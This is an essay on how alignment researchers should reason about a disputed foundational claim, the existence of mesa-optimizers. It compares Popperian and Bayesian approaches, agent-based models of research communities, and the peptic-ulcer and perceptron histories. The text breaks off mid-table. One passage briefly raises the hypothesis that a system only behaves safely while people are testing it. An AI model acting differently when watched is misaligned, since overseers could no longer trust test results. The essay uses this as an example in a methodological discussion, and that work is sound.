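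This stopping rule depends on what people can agree on and easily recheck, rather than on probability. Unlike the Bayesian rule, it ends the argument about what happened in a test and leaves researchers free to argue about the theory. For the agent that learned to solve mazes with red doors, "In this maze, the agent passed the blue door and went to a red wall" is a good basic statement. Researchers could accept it whether they think of goals as structures inside a network or as patterns in behaviour, and anyone with doubts could run the maze again. "This network contains an internal search" is a poor basic statement, because two people could examine the same network and still disagree about whether what they found was a search.

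Popper's rule is weakest where people cannot find any statement to agree on. Kuhn argued that what scientists observe depends partly on the theories they already hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if rival camps regularly disagreed about which reports to accept, no experiment could refute either side's theory. Many conceptual disputes in alignment are close to this. In the exchange under *Returning to ARC*, for example, two people spent several rounds finding out what they disagreed about. The rule cannot settle such a dispute, but it does suggest looking for something that both sides could check.

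Even when researchers agree on an observation that contradicts a theory, they can blame either the theory or another assumption. When astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune. Popper approved because the extra assumption led to a new prediction that might have failed. He disapproved of Marxists who explained away the survival of capitalism without predicting anything new. Suppose researchers examined a hundred networks for mesa-optimizers and found none. Defenders of H could reply that the tools were too crude. That reply would be fair if they also predicted that the same tools would miss a search algorithm deliberately built into a network, and then tested that prediction.

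### Acting without justification

People have to act on theories even if nobody can justify them. Popper advised preferring theories that have a lot of content and have survived severe tests, but a team usually has to choose between actions rather than theories. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (Masrani, 2020) adapts critical rationalism to decisions, borrowing terms from the physicist David Deutsch, a prominent follower of Popper. The team thinks up possible actions and arguments for each, then criticizes them as hard as it can and asks others to do the same. It repeats both steps "in rough proportion to how important the decision is", and takes the action that best survives. If more than one survives, it continues the process.

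Masrani researches Bayesian methods in machine learning and does not object to Bayesian statistics. For a critical rationalist, an expected-value calculation is one more criticism of an option. It is a good one when the possible actions and their values are clearly defined and the decision comes up many times, as in Go. Masrani came to think that AI risk deserves time and money because other people had successfully criticized the option of doing nothing.

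For Masrani, the main advantage is that people can invent new options. When a friend was wondering whether to quit a job, Masrani suggested going part-time, taking leave or changing something about the job. Comparing the expected utilities of quitting and staying would have been little help. The team with two agendas could benefit in the same way. At a credence of 0.6 in H, agenda A was worth 68 and a study of H that was right 80 percent of the time was worth 12. Suppose someone thinks of an agenda C, which is worth 75 whether or not H is true. The team can now get 75 without the study, so the study is worth only 7.6 and justifies a delay of less than two months instead of three. A Bayesian can do this arithmetic once someone has thought of C, but the arithmetic would not have led the team to look for it.

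Masrani also objects to probabilities that no data constrain. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that, based on the overall view of experts, there was roughly an even chance that AI agents would outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert answering that the chance is 0.00001 percent, and argues that nobody learns anything from either number, whereas they would from an argument. The same objection would apply to Christiano's figures for ARC's research, but Christiano also gave arguments, and the figures show which of them matter most. Someone who thinks ARC's approach has a 1 percent chance of success instead of 10 can therefore see which arguments to dispute. The objection is stronger against a number given without arguments.

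A team following this procedure might never reduce its list to one option, or might find good objections to every option and still have to act. To limit the process, Masrani proposes spending effort in proportion to the importance of the decision. The team then has to judge how much is at stake and whether more criticism is likely to help. A Bayesian value-of-information calculation uses roughly the same quantities but assigns numbers to them.

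### Why rely on a theory that has survived?

The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in 1981 that if corroboration only reports the past, it is unclear why anyone should rely on a corroborated theory in the future. For any theory that has passed all its tests, infinitely many others fit the same results and predict something different next time. Salmon argued that Popper's account gives no reason to expect better predictions from the theory that people happened to test. Peter Urbach added in 1984 that Popper gave every universal theory a probability of zero, so a corroborated theory and a refuted one would be equally improbable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such objections among the reasons many philosophers gave up Popper's method.

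The best reply accepts most of this. Parusniková (2019) sets it out in *Popperův flirt s dogmatismem* ("Popper's flirt with dogmatism"), in the spirit of Popper and his defender David Miller. Reason can eliminate false theories, but it cannot guarantee that a surviving theory is the best or the most reliable, so choosing one is always a risk. Still, a surviving theory may be true and a refuted one is not, which is reason enough to prefer the surviving theory. Scientists also don't need induction to make predictions, because they can deduce them from a universal theory and act on them as guesses.

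This answers Urbach's point, since a refuted theory is eliminated whatever its probability was. It answers Salmon's less well, because all of Salmon's rivals have survived too. Alignment researchers can't dismiss such rivals as artificial, as philosophers often can. "The agent is heading for doors" and "the agent is heading for red things" fit every training maze equally well. Likewise, "this system is safe" and "this system behaves safely while people are testing it" fit the same test results. A critical rationalist would look for a test that separates the two theories, such as a maze with blue doors, which is good advice when such a test exists. When none is available before a system's release, the critical rationalist can say that both theories have survived, but not how far to trust the theory that the system is safe.

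A Bayesian can put a number on that trust, which the decision in the last section required because release was worth the risk only above 99 percent. But if both theories predict the same test results, those results don't change the theories' relative odds, and the number comes from what the Bayesian believed beforehand. So Salmon's objection shows that critical rationalism provides no answer here, though it doesn't show that the Bayesian answer is well founded.

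### How much dogmatism to allow

Popper saw a place for dogmatism in science, though most of his critics thought he asked for too much criticism. He wrote in 1970 that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because people who give in to criticism too easily will never find out how powerful their theories are. In 1963 he had argued that researchers who accept defeat too easily may not notice that they were very nearly right. If a team had treated the failure of ARC's first conjecture about circuits as a refutation of the belief behind it, they would never have arrived at the present conjecture.

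Parusniková replies that Popper cannot say this without undermining his own view. His highest rule for science is never to shield a claim from refutation, and such a rule has no exceptions. Once he allows a period of protection, he needs to say how long it lasts and who decides when it ends, but he offers no criterion. She also notes that, in Popper's account of evolution, people are dogmatic by nature and acquired the habit of criticism late and with difficulty. If so, researchers are unlikely to abandon good ideas too quickly, and it is criticism that needs protection.

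Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, thinks the problem arises from asking how each scientist should behave. Popper wanted every scientist to be a critic, while Kuhn wanted nearly all of them to solve puzzles within a paradigm most of the time. Rowbottom asks instead what a group of scientists needs. He imagines two dogmatists who will each defend a pet theory no matter what, when only one of the theories can be true. Each looks for flaws in the other's theory and ways to save their own, more persistently than an open-minded colleague would. If everyone behaved like this, they would reach a stalemate, so the group also needs people with no stake in either theory to judge which side is winning. Others can apply the theories that have held up well. As long as there is no assumption that everyone holds dogmatically, the group as a whole leaves every assumption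 open to criticism.

Developing a theory does not require faith in it. Kuhn held that scientists can solve a paradigm's puzzles only if they take the paradigm for granted. Rowbottom calls this an elementary mistake, because people can pursue a paradigm without accepting it, by working out what would be the case if it were valid.

Rowbottom's first paper left open how many critics a group needs. *Kuhn vs. Popper on criticism and dogmatism in science, part II* (Rowbottom, 2013) shows that the balance of critics and dogmatists can be calculated once the group's rules for judging theories are fixed. Parusniková rejects the whole approach. She argues that it makes rationality depend on the psychology and politics of research groups, and that it is naive to expect critical discussion to arise in them by itself. The first complaint matters to a philosopher who wants a universal definition of reason,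 but much less to researchers who want to catch their field's mistakes. The second is more serious, because a small field whose members share teachers and funders may have no one who wants to attack a common assumption, and few people neutral enough to judge the attack. Researchers can also simulate whether stubborn members help or harm a group.

Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that even Kuhn's scientists persisted with their paradigm without being dogmatic. They had good evidence for it and no better alternative, so they had no good reason to attack it, and the fact that they didn't attack it doesn't mean they were unable or unwilling to. This defence works for eighteenth-century followers of Newton, who had a long list of successes, but people who build on a disputed claim about mesa-optimizers have no such list and would need another reason to persist.

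They could instead set a limit on how long they will protect the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that scientists must agree before a test which results would refute the theory. A team can likewise write down in advance a date or condition for reopening the question. Christiano's estimate of how soon ARC would notice that its bet was bad could serve as such a limit. The choice of limit is still somewhat arbitrary, so this would not satisfy Parusniková. But a team that sets its limit before seeing any results will find it harder to keep moving the limit.

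### Is a foundational claim simply true or false?

Both the Bayesian calculation and Popper's logic of refutation treat H as either true or false. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (Ngo, 2024) argues that this is a mistake for most interesting claims. In an example from David Chapman, someone asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true in one sense but false in the sense the person meant. Other claims are approximations. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but taken exactly it seems ridiculous, because every point on the Earth's surface would be equally far from the centre and there would be no mountains.

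Ngo concludes that people should reason about whole models of the world and how close each one is to the truth. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, and so is general relativity, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics. But general relativity is closer to the truth than Newton's mechanics, which is far closer than Aristotle's. Credences in the strict truth of each theory would not reflect these differences, because they would all be near zero.

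Ngo's second argument is about where models come from. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit rules out half the possibilities. If a thousand physicists had each contributed one new bit towards unifying quantum mechanics with general relativity, they would have narrowed the field to about one possibility in 10³⁰¹. They still haven't solved the problem, because most of the work is constructing a good theory in the first place, and Bayesianism offers almost no account of how to do that. Ngo would keep Bayesianism for simple cases where people have already listed all the hypotheses and exactly one is true. His own position is closer to Popper's, although he thinks Popper and Deutsch threw away too much of what Bayesians got right.

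The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied under the essay that degrees of truth do not help. We want to know which meaning the speaker intended when a word is ambiguous, and the error in metres when a distance is approximate. A single number for "how true" the sentence is loses this information. Wentworth would treat the intended meaning as another unknown in a Bayesian model. Ngo answered that sometimes no intended meaning exists. A friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count. Wentworth replied that a Bayesian model can contain a variable that stays uncertain even when every physical fact is known. Ngo was not persuaded, because vagueness does not obey the laws of probability. Someone who gave "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of 0.8 to allow for vagueness would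 have to give at least 0.8 to the claim that every point on its surface is equally far from its centre, which is plainly false.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, defended degrees of truth for a different reason. Let v be the truth value of the sentence "this sentence is false", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The sentence is true to the extent that it is false, so v = 1 − v, which rules out 0 and 1 and gives v = ½. Other paradoxical sentences need other values, and Demski pointed to a logic that allows every value between 0 and 1, although a language using it can no longer pick out complete truth exactly. Wentworth largely accepted this for sentences that refer to themselves, but expected the result to look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes.

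A team that has to choose an agenda can mostly follow Wentworth. A credence of 0.6 in "networks contain mesa-optimizers" mixes doubt about what is inside networks with doubt about what "mesa-optimizer" means. The team can replace that claim with more exact ones, for example that networks search through long plans, that they look only a few steps ahead, or that they do neither. It can then give each claim its own credence and payoffs, which requires no new logic. Ngo himself says that nobody has yet defined degrees of truth, so the team could not calculate with them anyway. This reply doesn't answer his second argument, because splitting the claim helps only with the versions somebody has thought of. Wentworth agrees that Bayesianism alone offers little guidance on how to find the others.

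### Both theories applied to one claim

Suppose the team's credence in H is 0.85 and the payoffs are the same as before. A Bayesian would still start on agenda A and return to the question only when a sufficiently accurate study is cheap enough. A critical rationalist would also start on A, if it had survived criticism better than B and any other alternative the team could think of. The team would then treat H as a guess, write down what would refute it, and welcome attempts to do so. Under either theory, the team need not wait for agreement but should not announce that H is established.

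The two views seem to disagree about the study that is right 80 percent of the time. Popper would want somebody to run it even though it cannot change the team's decision. Most of this disagreement comes from the difference between practical and epistemic reasons for running a study, since Popper cared about the growth of knowledge.

Critical rationalists and Bayesians disagree more deeply about criticism. Suppose an outsider tells the team that "internal search" is a confused idea, that nothing in a network corresponds to it, and that both agendas are therefore badly designed. The team expects little from a discussion and would rather get on with its work. To a critical rationalist, the objection remains unanswered even if answering it would be a poor use of time. A Bayesian can estimate the value of listening. Suppose that if the critic is right, agenda A is worth only 20 and a better agenda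 would be worth 80. With a 5 percent chance that the critic is right, hearing the argument out is worth up to 3, or about three weeks of delay if each month of delay loses 4. With a 1 percent chance, it is worth up to 0.6, or less than five days.

The team has to choose between 5 percent and 1 percent without any data and before it has understood the objection, and Masrani rejects this kind of number. Masrani accepts expected value as a criticism where the options and payoffs are well defined and the decision repeats, but a dispute over a foundational question usually meets neither condition. The payoffs for A and B also depend on H meaning something, which the critic denies, so a low expected payoff is a weak reason to ignore the critic.

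Critical rationalism has the opposite weakness, because critics can always raise another objection, and a team that had to answer all of them would never build anything. Assigning one person to listen to critics delays the work much less than stopping it. If a team of ten did this, and the loss from delay fell to a tenth, even a 1 percent chance that the critic was right would justify about six weeks of that person's time.

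## Computer models of research communities that settle too soon

People who keep working on an unpopular answer may help their field or merely slow it down, and it is hard to test which by experiment. An experimenter could rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten people, but the philosopher Zollman (2025) points out that this would be difficult with a thousand. Some philosophers of science therefore simulate research communities on computers. Zollman published the best-known of these models in 2007 and 2010, adapting them from a model in economics. In them, reasonable people who share all their results can settle on the wrong answer and never discover their mistake.

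### Two treatments and a network

Suppose ten doctors can treat a disease with an old drug, which works half the time, or a new one, whose success rate they don't know. In each round of the simulation, every doctor treats some patients with whichever drug they currently think is better. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to in a network. In Zollman's first version, the new drug's success rate is either slightly above or slightly below a half. In the second, the doctors are unsure about both drugs, and either drug could have any success rate.

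The doctors can learn about the new drug only while somebody is using it. A doctor who starts with a uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the doctor's estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If only one of the first four patients recovers, the estimate is 2/6, or 0.33. That is below the old drug's rate of 0.5, so the doctor goes back to the old drug. If nobody else is using the new one, no more evidence arrives, and the estimate stays at 0.33 however good the drug is.

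Now suppose the new drug really works 60 percent of the time. One doctor with four patients has an 18 percent chance of giving up on it after the first round. If ten such doctors pool their 40 results, the chance of a misleading total falls to 7 percent, but a misleading total makes all ten give up. If they don't share results, the chance that all ten give up is about three in a hundred million, but those who give up can't learn from those who continue. A sparse network is a compromise in which misleading results spread slowly enough that somebody usually continues with the better drug, and that person's results eventually reach everyone.

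The doctor who gave up on the new drug should still assign a 19 percent chance to its being better. Learning its true success rate would be worth about 21 extra recoveries per thousand later patients, while trying it on 20 more people would lose about three recoveries. A Bayesian who looked ahead would therefore keep testing if enough patients were still to come. Zollman's agents stop because they care only about the current round. Zollman defended this assumption by arguing that scientists' careers depend on current successes and that each scientist would rather let others test the options that look worse. If he is right, communities settle too soon because their members are short-sighted, and the models don't count against Bayesian reasoning.

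### Sparse communication and stubbornness

Zollman compared three kinds of network. In a ring, each agent hears from two neighbours. A wheel adds a central agent linked to everyone, and in a complete network all agents hear from each other. Each agent ran 1,000 trials per round, and the success rates of the two treatments differed by only 0.001. The ring was the most likely to reach the right answer and the complete network the least likely, but networks with more connections agreed faster. Zollman found the same pattern across every possible network of six agents. He was inspired by the history of ulcer research, in which one influential study led most of the field to abandon a correct hypothesis.

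Stubborn agents can protect a community in the same way as sparse communication. A prior works like a record of imaginary earlier trials, with a uniform prior equivalent to one success and one failure. A doctor whose prior is equivalent to 60 successes and 40 failures would still estimate 0.59 after seeing one success in four, and would keep using the treatment. In Zollman's original simulations, priors were equivalent to at most four successes and four failures. When the maximum was raised to around 3,000 of each, rings, wheels and complete networks of seven agents did about equally well. With still stronger priors, the complete network was by far the best, because the agents kept testing long enough to make good use of the results they shared.

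The rings did worse as priors got stronger, because many had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Suppose a doctor's prior is equivalent to seeing 40 successes and 60 failures, and the drug really works 60 percent of the time. It takes about 100 trials by other people to change this doctor's mind. Nine colleagues who each use the drug on four patients per round will produce those trials in three rounds, but two neighbours will need thirteen. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period in which it tests several hypotheses before converging on one. Stubbornness and poor communication can each provide such a period, but together they make it last too long.

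Popper's defence of limited dogmatism therefore looks stronger in a field where researchers share results freely. People who defend a disputed answer for years do less harm if they read their critics' work and publish their own.

### How hard the problem has to be

The difference of 0.001 between the two treatments' success rates matters a great deal. With a difference that small, the better treatment succeeds fewer than 500 times in about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 trials, so a single batch is hardly better than a coin flip. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) with larger differences, other group sizes and other numbers of trials, running each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten agents, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the better treatment's success rate was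 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525. At that rate, only about 5 percent of batches are misleading, so almost every community gets the answer right and the ring just takes longer.

Larger groups also have less to gain from sparse communication. With 100 agents and the original difference of 0.001, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Smaller batches increased the ring's advantage in accuracy because agents updated more often on short streaks of luck.

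Other kinds of model have produced similar results. Pöyhönen (2017) simulated scientists who search for good solutions in different ways, and found that learning from each other and having a mix of approaches helped only on sufficiently difficult problems. Researchers still disagree about which network is best for hard problems. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes a long-standing debate in which some studies favour networks that slow information down and others favour efficient ones.

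Some hard problems don't justify a long delay. In Zollman's setting, a community that settles on the worse treatment loses one success per thousand patients, and avoiding that loss would rarely justify nearly 2,000 extra rounds of research. The dispute over mesa-optimizers is a better candidate for deliberate diversity, because it is hard to settle without good tests and a mistake could do great harm.

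Even then, telling researchers less is an odd remedy for having too little data. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some agents keep investigating the option that looks worse, or to require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone confirms or rejects a theory. Either way, everyone can still use all the data. In the example of the ten doctors, suppose the first 40 trials of the new drug produced 18 successes, so that the shared estimate fell to 0.45. If one doctor kept using the drug and its true rate was 0.6, about 20 more trials, or five rounds of that doctor's work, would typically bring the estimate back to 0.5. If the true rate was 0.4 instead, the doctor would lose only two recoveries on average over those five rounds.

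Changing how much agents explore can also reverse the effect of the network. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman modelled agents who sometimes deliberately try the option that looks worse. When Rosenstock and colleagues repeated this, the ring did better than the complete network if agents explored 5 percent of the time, but worse if they explored 35 percent of the time. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize. A field in which many people already test unpopular ideas would therefore gain nothing by restricting communication.

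### Conformity and copying

So far the agents have cared only about which treatment works. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a preference for doing what one's neighbours do. If *a* neighbours used treatment A in the last round and *b* used B, an agent values A at

k(a − b) + (estimated success rate of A),

and values B in the same way with *a* and *b* swapped. The number *k* measures how much the agent wants to conform. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that A works half the time and B 60 percent of the time, has six neighbours who all use A, and has a *k* of 0.01. A is then worth 0.56 and B only 0.54, so the agent uses A. The agent knows better than the group but produces no data that could persuade anyone else.

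Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity generally made communities less likely to reach an accurate consensus. Some networks split permanently into groups with different beliefs and practices. Conformity often helped in Zollman's earlier model, but there each agent received only one private piece of evidence at the start, which was more likely to be right than wrong, and afterwards could only announce opinions. Following the majority was therefore a way to pool independent evidence, but scientists who can read each other's data have less need to rely on majority opinion.

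This gives alignment researchers a reason to find out how colleagues reached a view before counting their agreement as evidence for it. Agreement among ten people is informative if each thought the question through independently, but if nine of them adopted the tenth's view, it adds little to what that one person knew.

Besides copying the majority, researchers copy colleagues who seem successful. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) tested this second kind of copying in 2,301 simulations. The simulated world had patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. Between 20 and 200 agents shared 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds, and each agent's theory was a small neural network trained to predict results. Agents whose theories did badly were more likely to replace parts of them with parts of another agent's theory. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly agents preferred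 to copy from the theories that seemed best.

An agent could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data collected so far, but Louis and Dubova could also check it against the whole simulated world. Agents overestimated their theories even when they never copied anyone, and they did so more as the world became more complex. A stronger preference for successful colleagues correlated with slightly better apparent performance (0.17) and almost no change in average true performance (−0.05), but the worst quarter of theories improved (0.36) and the best quarter got considerably worse (−0.57).

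Copying reduced the variety of theories, so agents got rid of bad ideas but found fewer excellent ones. It also spread theories that fit noise in the agents' data. Louis and Dubova then had an optimizer adjust the agents' copying habits and the complexity of their theories to make the theories look as successful as possible. Compared with random settings, the optimized settings ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for true success.

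So copying is a better policy when avoiding terrible answers matters more than finding the best one. A developer choosing among safety checks for next month's release may be in that position, but a field choosing a foundation for decades of work usually isn't. The simulations may exaggerate the harm from copying, since all the agents in a run had the same copying habits and each held only one theory at a time. In a real field, some people copy and others don't, and Louis and Dubova left that case for later work.

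### Practical ways to preserve diversity

Many things can keep a community from agreeing too soon, and some of them are bad in other ways. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, collected seven from the modelling literature:

- fewer links between researchers
- stubbornness
- confirmation bias
- funders who actively support risky or exploratory work
- distrust between groups
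- companies that keep their research secret
- a dominant group that ignores the testimony of a marginalized one

Each has improved learning for at least part of a community in some model, but nobody should set out to create most of them. Wu and O'Connor rule out several as impractical or unethical. In Wu's model of company secrecy, for example, the companies learn from everyone's results, while everyone else has less data and so spends longer on inferior options. This preserves diversity, but only the companies benefit. Similarly, in the model where one group ignores another, the ignored group still hears everyone's results and tends to reach the truth more often than it would in a fair community, while the group that ignores it misses out.

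Wu and O'Connor see three promising measures. Funders could coordinate who works on what, companies could be required to share their research, and institutions could promote the work of scholars whom their field tends to overlook. Funders could help because exploration has a free-rider problem. Everyone benefits when somebody tests an unlikely idea, but the person who tests it bears most of the burden. A funder can pay people to test such ideas, so that nobody has to act irrationally to do it. Funding is also a way to get the mix of critics, defenders and neutral judges that Rowbottom recommends.

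Maintaining diversity can take a lot of resources, though. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared the effects of network density, community size, the strength of prior beliefs, more adaptive ways of learning, and weak ties. Reducing the number of links was only one way to avoid settling too early, and gains in accuracy often used a lot of resources. A field should therefore ask what it would give up for another year of diversity, as well as whether that year would help. As with the two agendas, it gives up much less if teams can build in the meantime.

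### Agents with rival theories

In most of these models, each agent works on one option at a time, so a community loses an option when its last supporter gives up. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates agents who each hold two theories at once. In one theory, burning things release a substance called phlogiston and so lose mass. In the other, they take up oxygen and so gain mass. Each agent keeps a set of estimates under each theory and a probability for each theory as a whole. For comparison, other agents have only one set of estimates and no way to represent a choice between theories.

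In the first experiment, 16 agents saw burning materials lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain it. They kept their original view until the new evidence outweighed the old, then went through a period of uncertainty before moving to the oxygen theory. An agent with a single set of estimates would only have adjusted them.

The other two experiments distinguished between agents sharing what they would expect if a theory were true and sharing how strongly they supported it. In one experiment, eight agents observed only how much gas the material took up and eight observed only its change in mass. When they shared only their expectations under each theory, the mass observers came to favour oxygen and the gas observers came to favour phlogiston. Both theories predicted the same average gas uptake, so the gas observers' preference seems to have come from a small difference in how precisely each theory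 predicted it. When the agents also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

In the last experiment, four agents saw all the evidence turn against phlogiston and twenty saw only weak signs of it. The twenty became nearly certain of the oxygen theory if agents shared their support, but not within 600 rounds if they kept it private. When agents shared only their expectations, the twenty made modestly better predictions but moved to the oxygen theory even more slowly than with no communication.

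Adopting other agents' verdicts worked well here, unlike in the results on copying, because the four well-informed agents were right and the support they shared was a running total of how well each theory had predicted new observations. Louis and Dubova's agents judged a theory by data it had already been fitted to, which made bad theories look good. Colleagues' verdicts are therefore more useful when they rest on predictions made in advance.

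Alignment researchers could report their predictions separately from their confidence in the assumptions behind them. For example, a researcher might say what they would expect to find in a network if it contained a mesa-optimizer, and also how likely they think it is to contain one. A colleague who disagrees about the likelihood could still use the prediction.

Hallgren and colleagues did not show that holding several theories leads to better science. Their agents received both theories at the start, could not invent a third, and did not choose their own experiments. Both theories also remained available throughout, so the simulations could not measure what a community loses by abandoning one.

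### When researchers disagree about what counts as success

In most of these models, the agents respond to data, whereas a conceptual dispute consists largely of arguments. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) presents a model whose agents respond to arguments. Each theory is a branching set of hypotheses that agents explore one at a time. Arguments from rival theories can attack a hypothesis. The hypothesis counts as defended if arguments from its own theory counterattack every attacking argument. Agents prefer the theory with the most defended hypotheses, and when they discover an attack, they look for a reply before giving up. Receiving information takes time away from their own research.

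In this model, sharing more information helped or at least did no harm, and groups that shared nothing did worst. When each group worked on a single theory, agents who hid the attacks they had found on their own theory were less successful than honest ones. Success meant only that no theory had more agents working on it than the best one, so the community did not have to agree. These results are a reason to doubt that Zollman's warning about communication applies to debates, where people can answer a misleading objection instead of giving in to it.

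Borg and colleagues also object that Zollman's models don't separate choosing what to work on from judging what is true. An agent in these models who thinks the new drug is probably worse stops using it. But the Alignment Research Center pursues an approach that its head gives less than even odds of working, because success would be so valuable. If enough researchers choose projects this way, a field can keep studying several answers without restricting communication or encouraging anyone to be stubborn.

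Even in this model, the agents agree about which arguments attack which, and one theory is objectively the best. The models of drugs and treatments also have a fixed question, a fixed list of options and a measure of success that everyone accepts. Researchers in a conceptual dispute often lack all of these. Suppose two researchers study the same 40 networks to see whether most of them have goals of their own. Fifteen networks pursue something consistently and also seem to run an internal search, ten pursue something consistently with no sign of a search, and fifteen do neither. A researcher who thinks of goals as patterns in behaviour counts 25 networks with goals, while one who requires an internal search counts 15. Starting from uniform priors, they estimate the probability that a network has goals at 0.62 and 0.38. They have shared all their data and made no mistakes, but they disagree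 about whether most networks have goals, and seeing more networks in the same proportions would make each of them more confident.

More connections between these two researchers would help only if the researchers used them to discuss what to count. A model with a fixed list of options also could not show whether they would do better to drop the word "goal" and ask two narrower questions.

It is also unclear how often real fields settle too early in the way Zollman described. Rosenstock and colleagues treat the models as showing what could happen in real communities, and warn that nobody has a good sense of which communities match which model. To apply the results to alignment, someone would have to estimate how many people work independently on a question, how informative their experiments are, and how often they test ideas they doubt.

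## Historical cases of questions closed too early

The ulcer study that inspired Zollman's models is one of three standard examples of scientists closing a question too early. The others are a 1969 book about neural networks and a 1932 proof about quantum mechanics. In the usual telling of each, a respected researcher gets a narrow result, other researchers mistake it for a general one, and the field loses years or decades. Historians and philosophers have since checked parts of these stories and found some of those parts inaccurate.

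### Peptic ulcers

Peptic ulcers are sores in the stomach or just below it, and up to 10 percent of people get them. In the early twentieth century some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined the stomach lining of 1,180 people and found no bacteria. In the usual telling, his colleagues concluded that bacteria could not live in the human stomach, and for about thirty years they treated ulcers mainly by reducing acid.

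Palmer had used a stain that is unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Freedberg and Barron had found such bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940 and had warned about the choice of stain, in a paper that Palmer cited. His study showed only that spiral bacteria did not turn up under one stain, which does not establish that the stomach is sterile.

In *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, Thagard (1997) describes how two doctors in Perth, Australia, reopened the question of what causes ulcers. In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren happened to notice spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy. He asked for a silver stain, which made them much easier to see. Barry Marshall, who was still in training, joined him in 1981. The laboratory discarded its culture plates after two days, and some thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed. Over the long Easter weekend in 1982, one plate stayed in the incubator for five days,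 and the bacteria grew. In Warren and Marshall's study of 100 patients, all 13 with ulcers just below the stomach had the bacterium. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's submission to its next meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 it received.

The bacteria might still have been harmless and merely settled in tissue that was already damaged, so the researchers tried killing them. In a trial by Marshall, Warren and others, ulcers returned within a year in 84 percent of patients who still had the bacterium and 21 percent of those who did not. In an Austrian trial, ulcers returned in 85 percent of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2 percent of those who also took antibiotics. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994.

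Warren and Marshall are also the main source of the story about Palmer. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested whether anyone was still working on the bacterial hypothesis when Palmer published. They searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. They found 184, obtained 163 and excluded one that was mislabelled. They then searched the remaining 162 for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (for spirochetes, a kind of spiral bacteria) and read the surrounding passages. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 papers contained "acid".

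The count for "acid" exaggerates the contrast, because almost any paper about the stomach will mention acid, whatever its author believes. Four papers out of 162 is better evidence. Radomski and colleagues also ran a broader search of PubMed records. In 1943–1953, 10 of the 2,579 records that mentioned peptic ulcers also had a word beginning with "bacter". In 1954–1964, 13 of 3,251 did. That is about 0.4 percent in both periods. The counts are small, and most of the 10 papers from the earlier period were about something else, but there is no sign of a drop after Palmer.

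The hypothesis had other problems. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and nobody could reproduce their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection spread from places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgically removing the infected parts. Meanwhile, surgeons found that they could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Doctors also saw ulcers surge among soldiers in the Second World War and blamed stress. After the war, a few researchers reported bacteria in the stomach but did not think the bacteria caused anything.

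If Radomski and colleagues are right, hardly anyone was left with a reason to object to Palmer's stain, which makes it less surprising that nobody did. Their study covers only English-language papers and starts in 1943, so it can't show when the decline began. Citation records from the period are too sparse to count how many people relied on Palmer, who may still have discouraged a revival.

Even so, the question was probably closed too early. Radomski and colleagues cite an earlier argument that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing in the 1950s, because researchers already had the means to answer each of the main objections to it. They could have stained more samples with silver without accepting the hypothesis, and the disease was common enough to justify a cheap test of an unlikely idea.

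### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is high enough and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt also had a procedure for learning the weights from examples, which finds weights that classify every example correctly in a finite number of steps if such weights exist. According to *RcTorch* (2022), the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

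In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that for some simple tasks no correct weights exist. One such task is parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the perceptron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) lists what the weights would have to satisfy:

| Input | Correct output | Condition |
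| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
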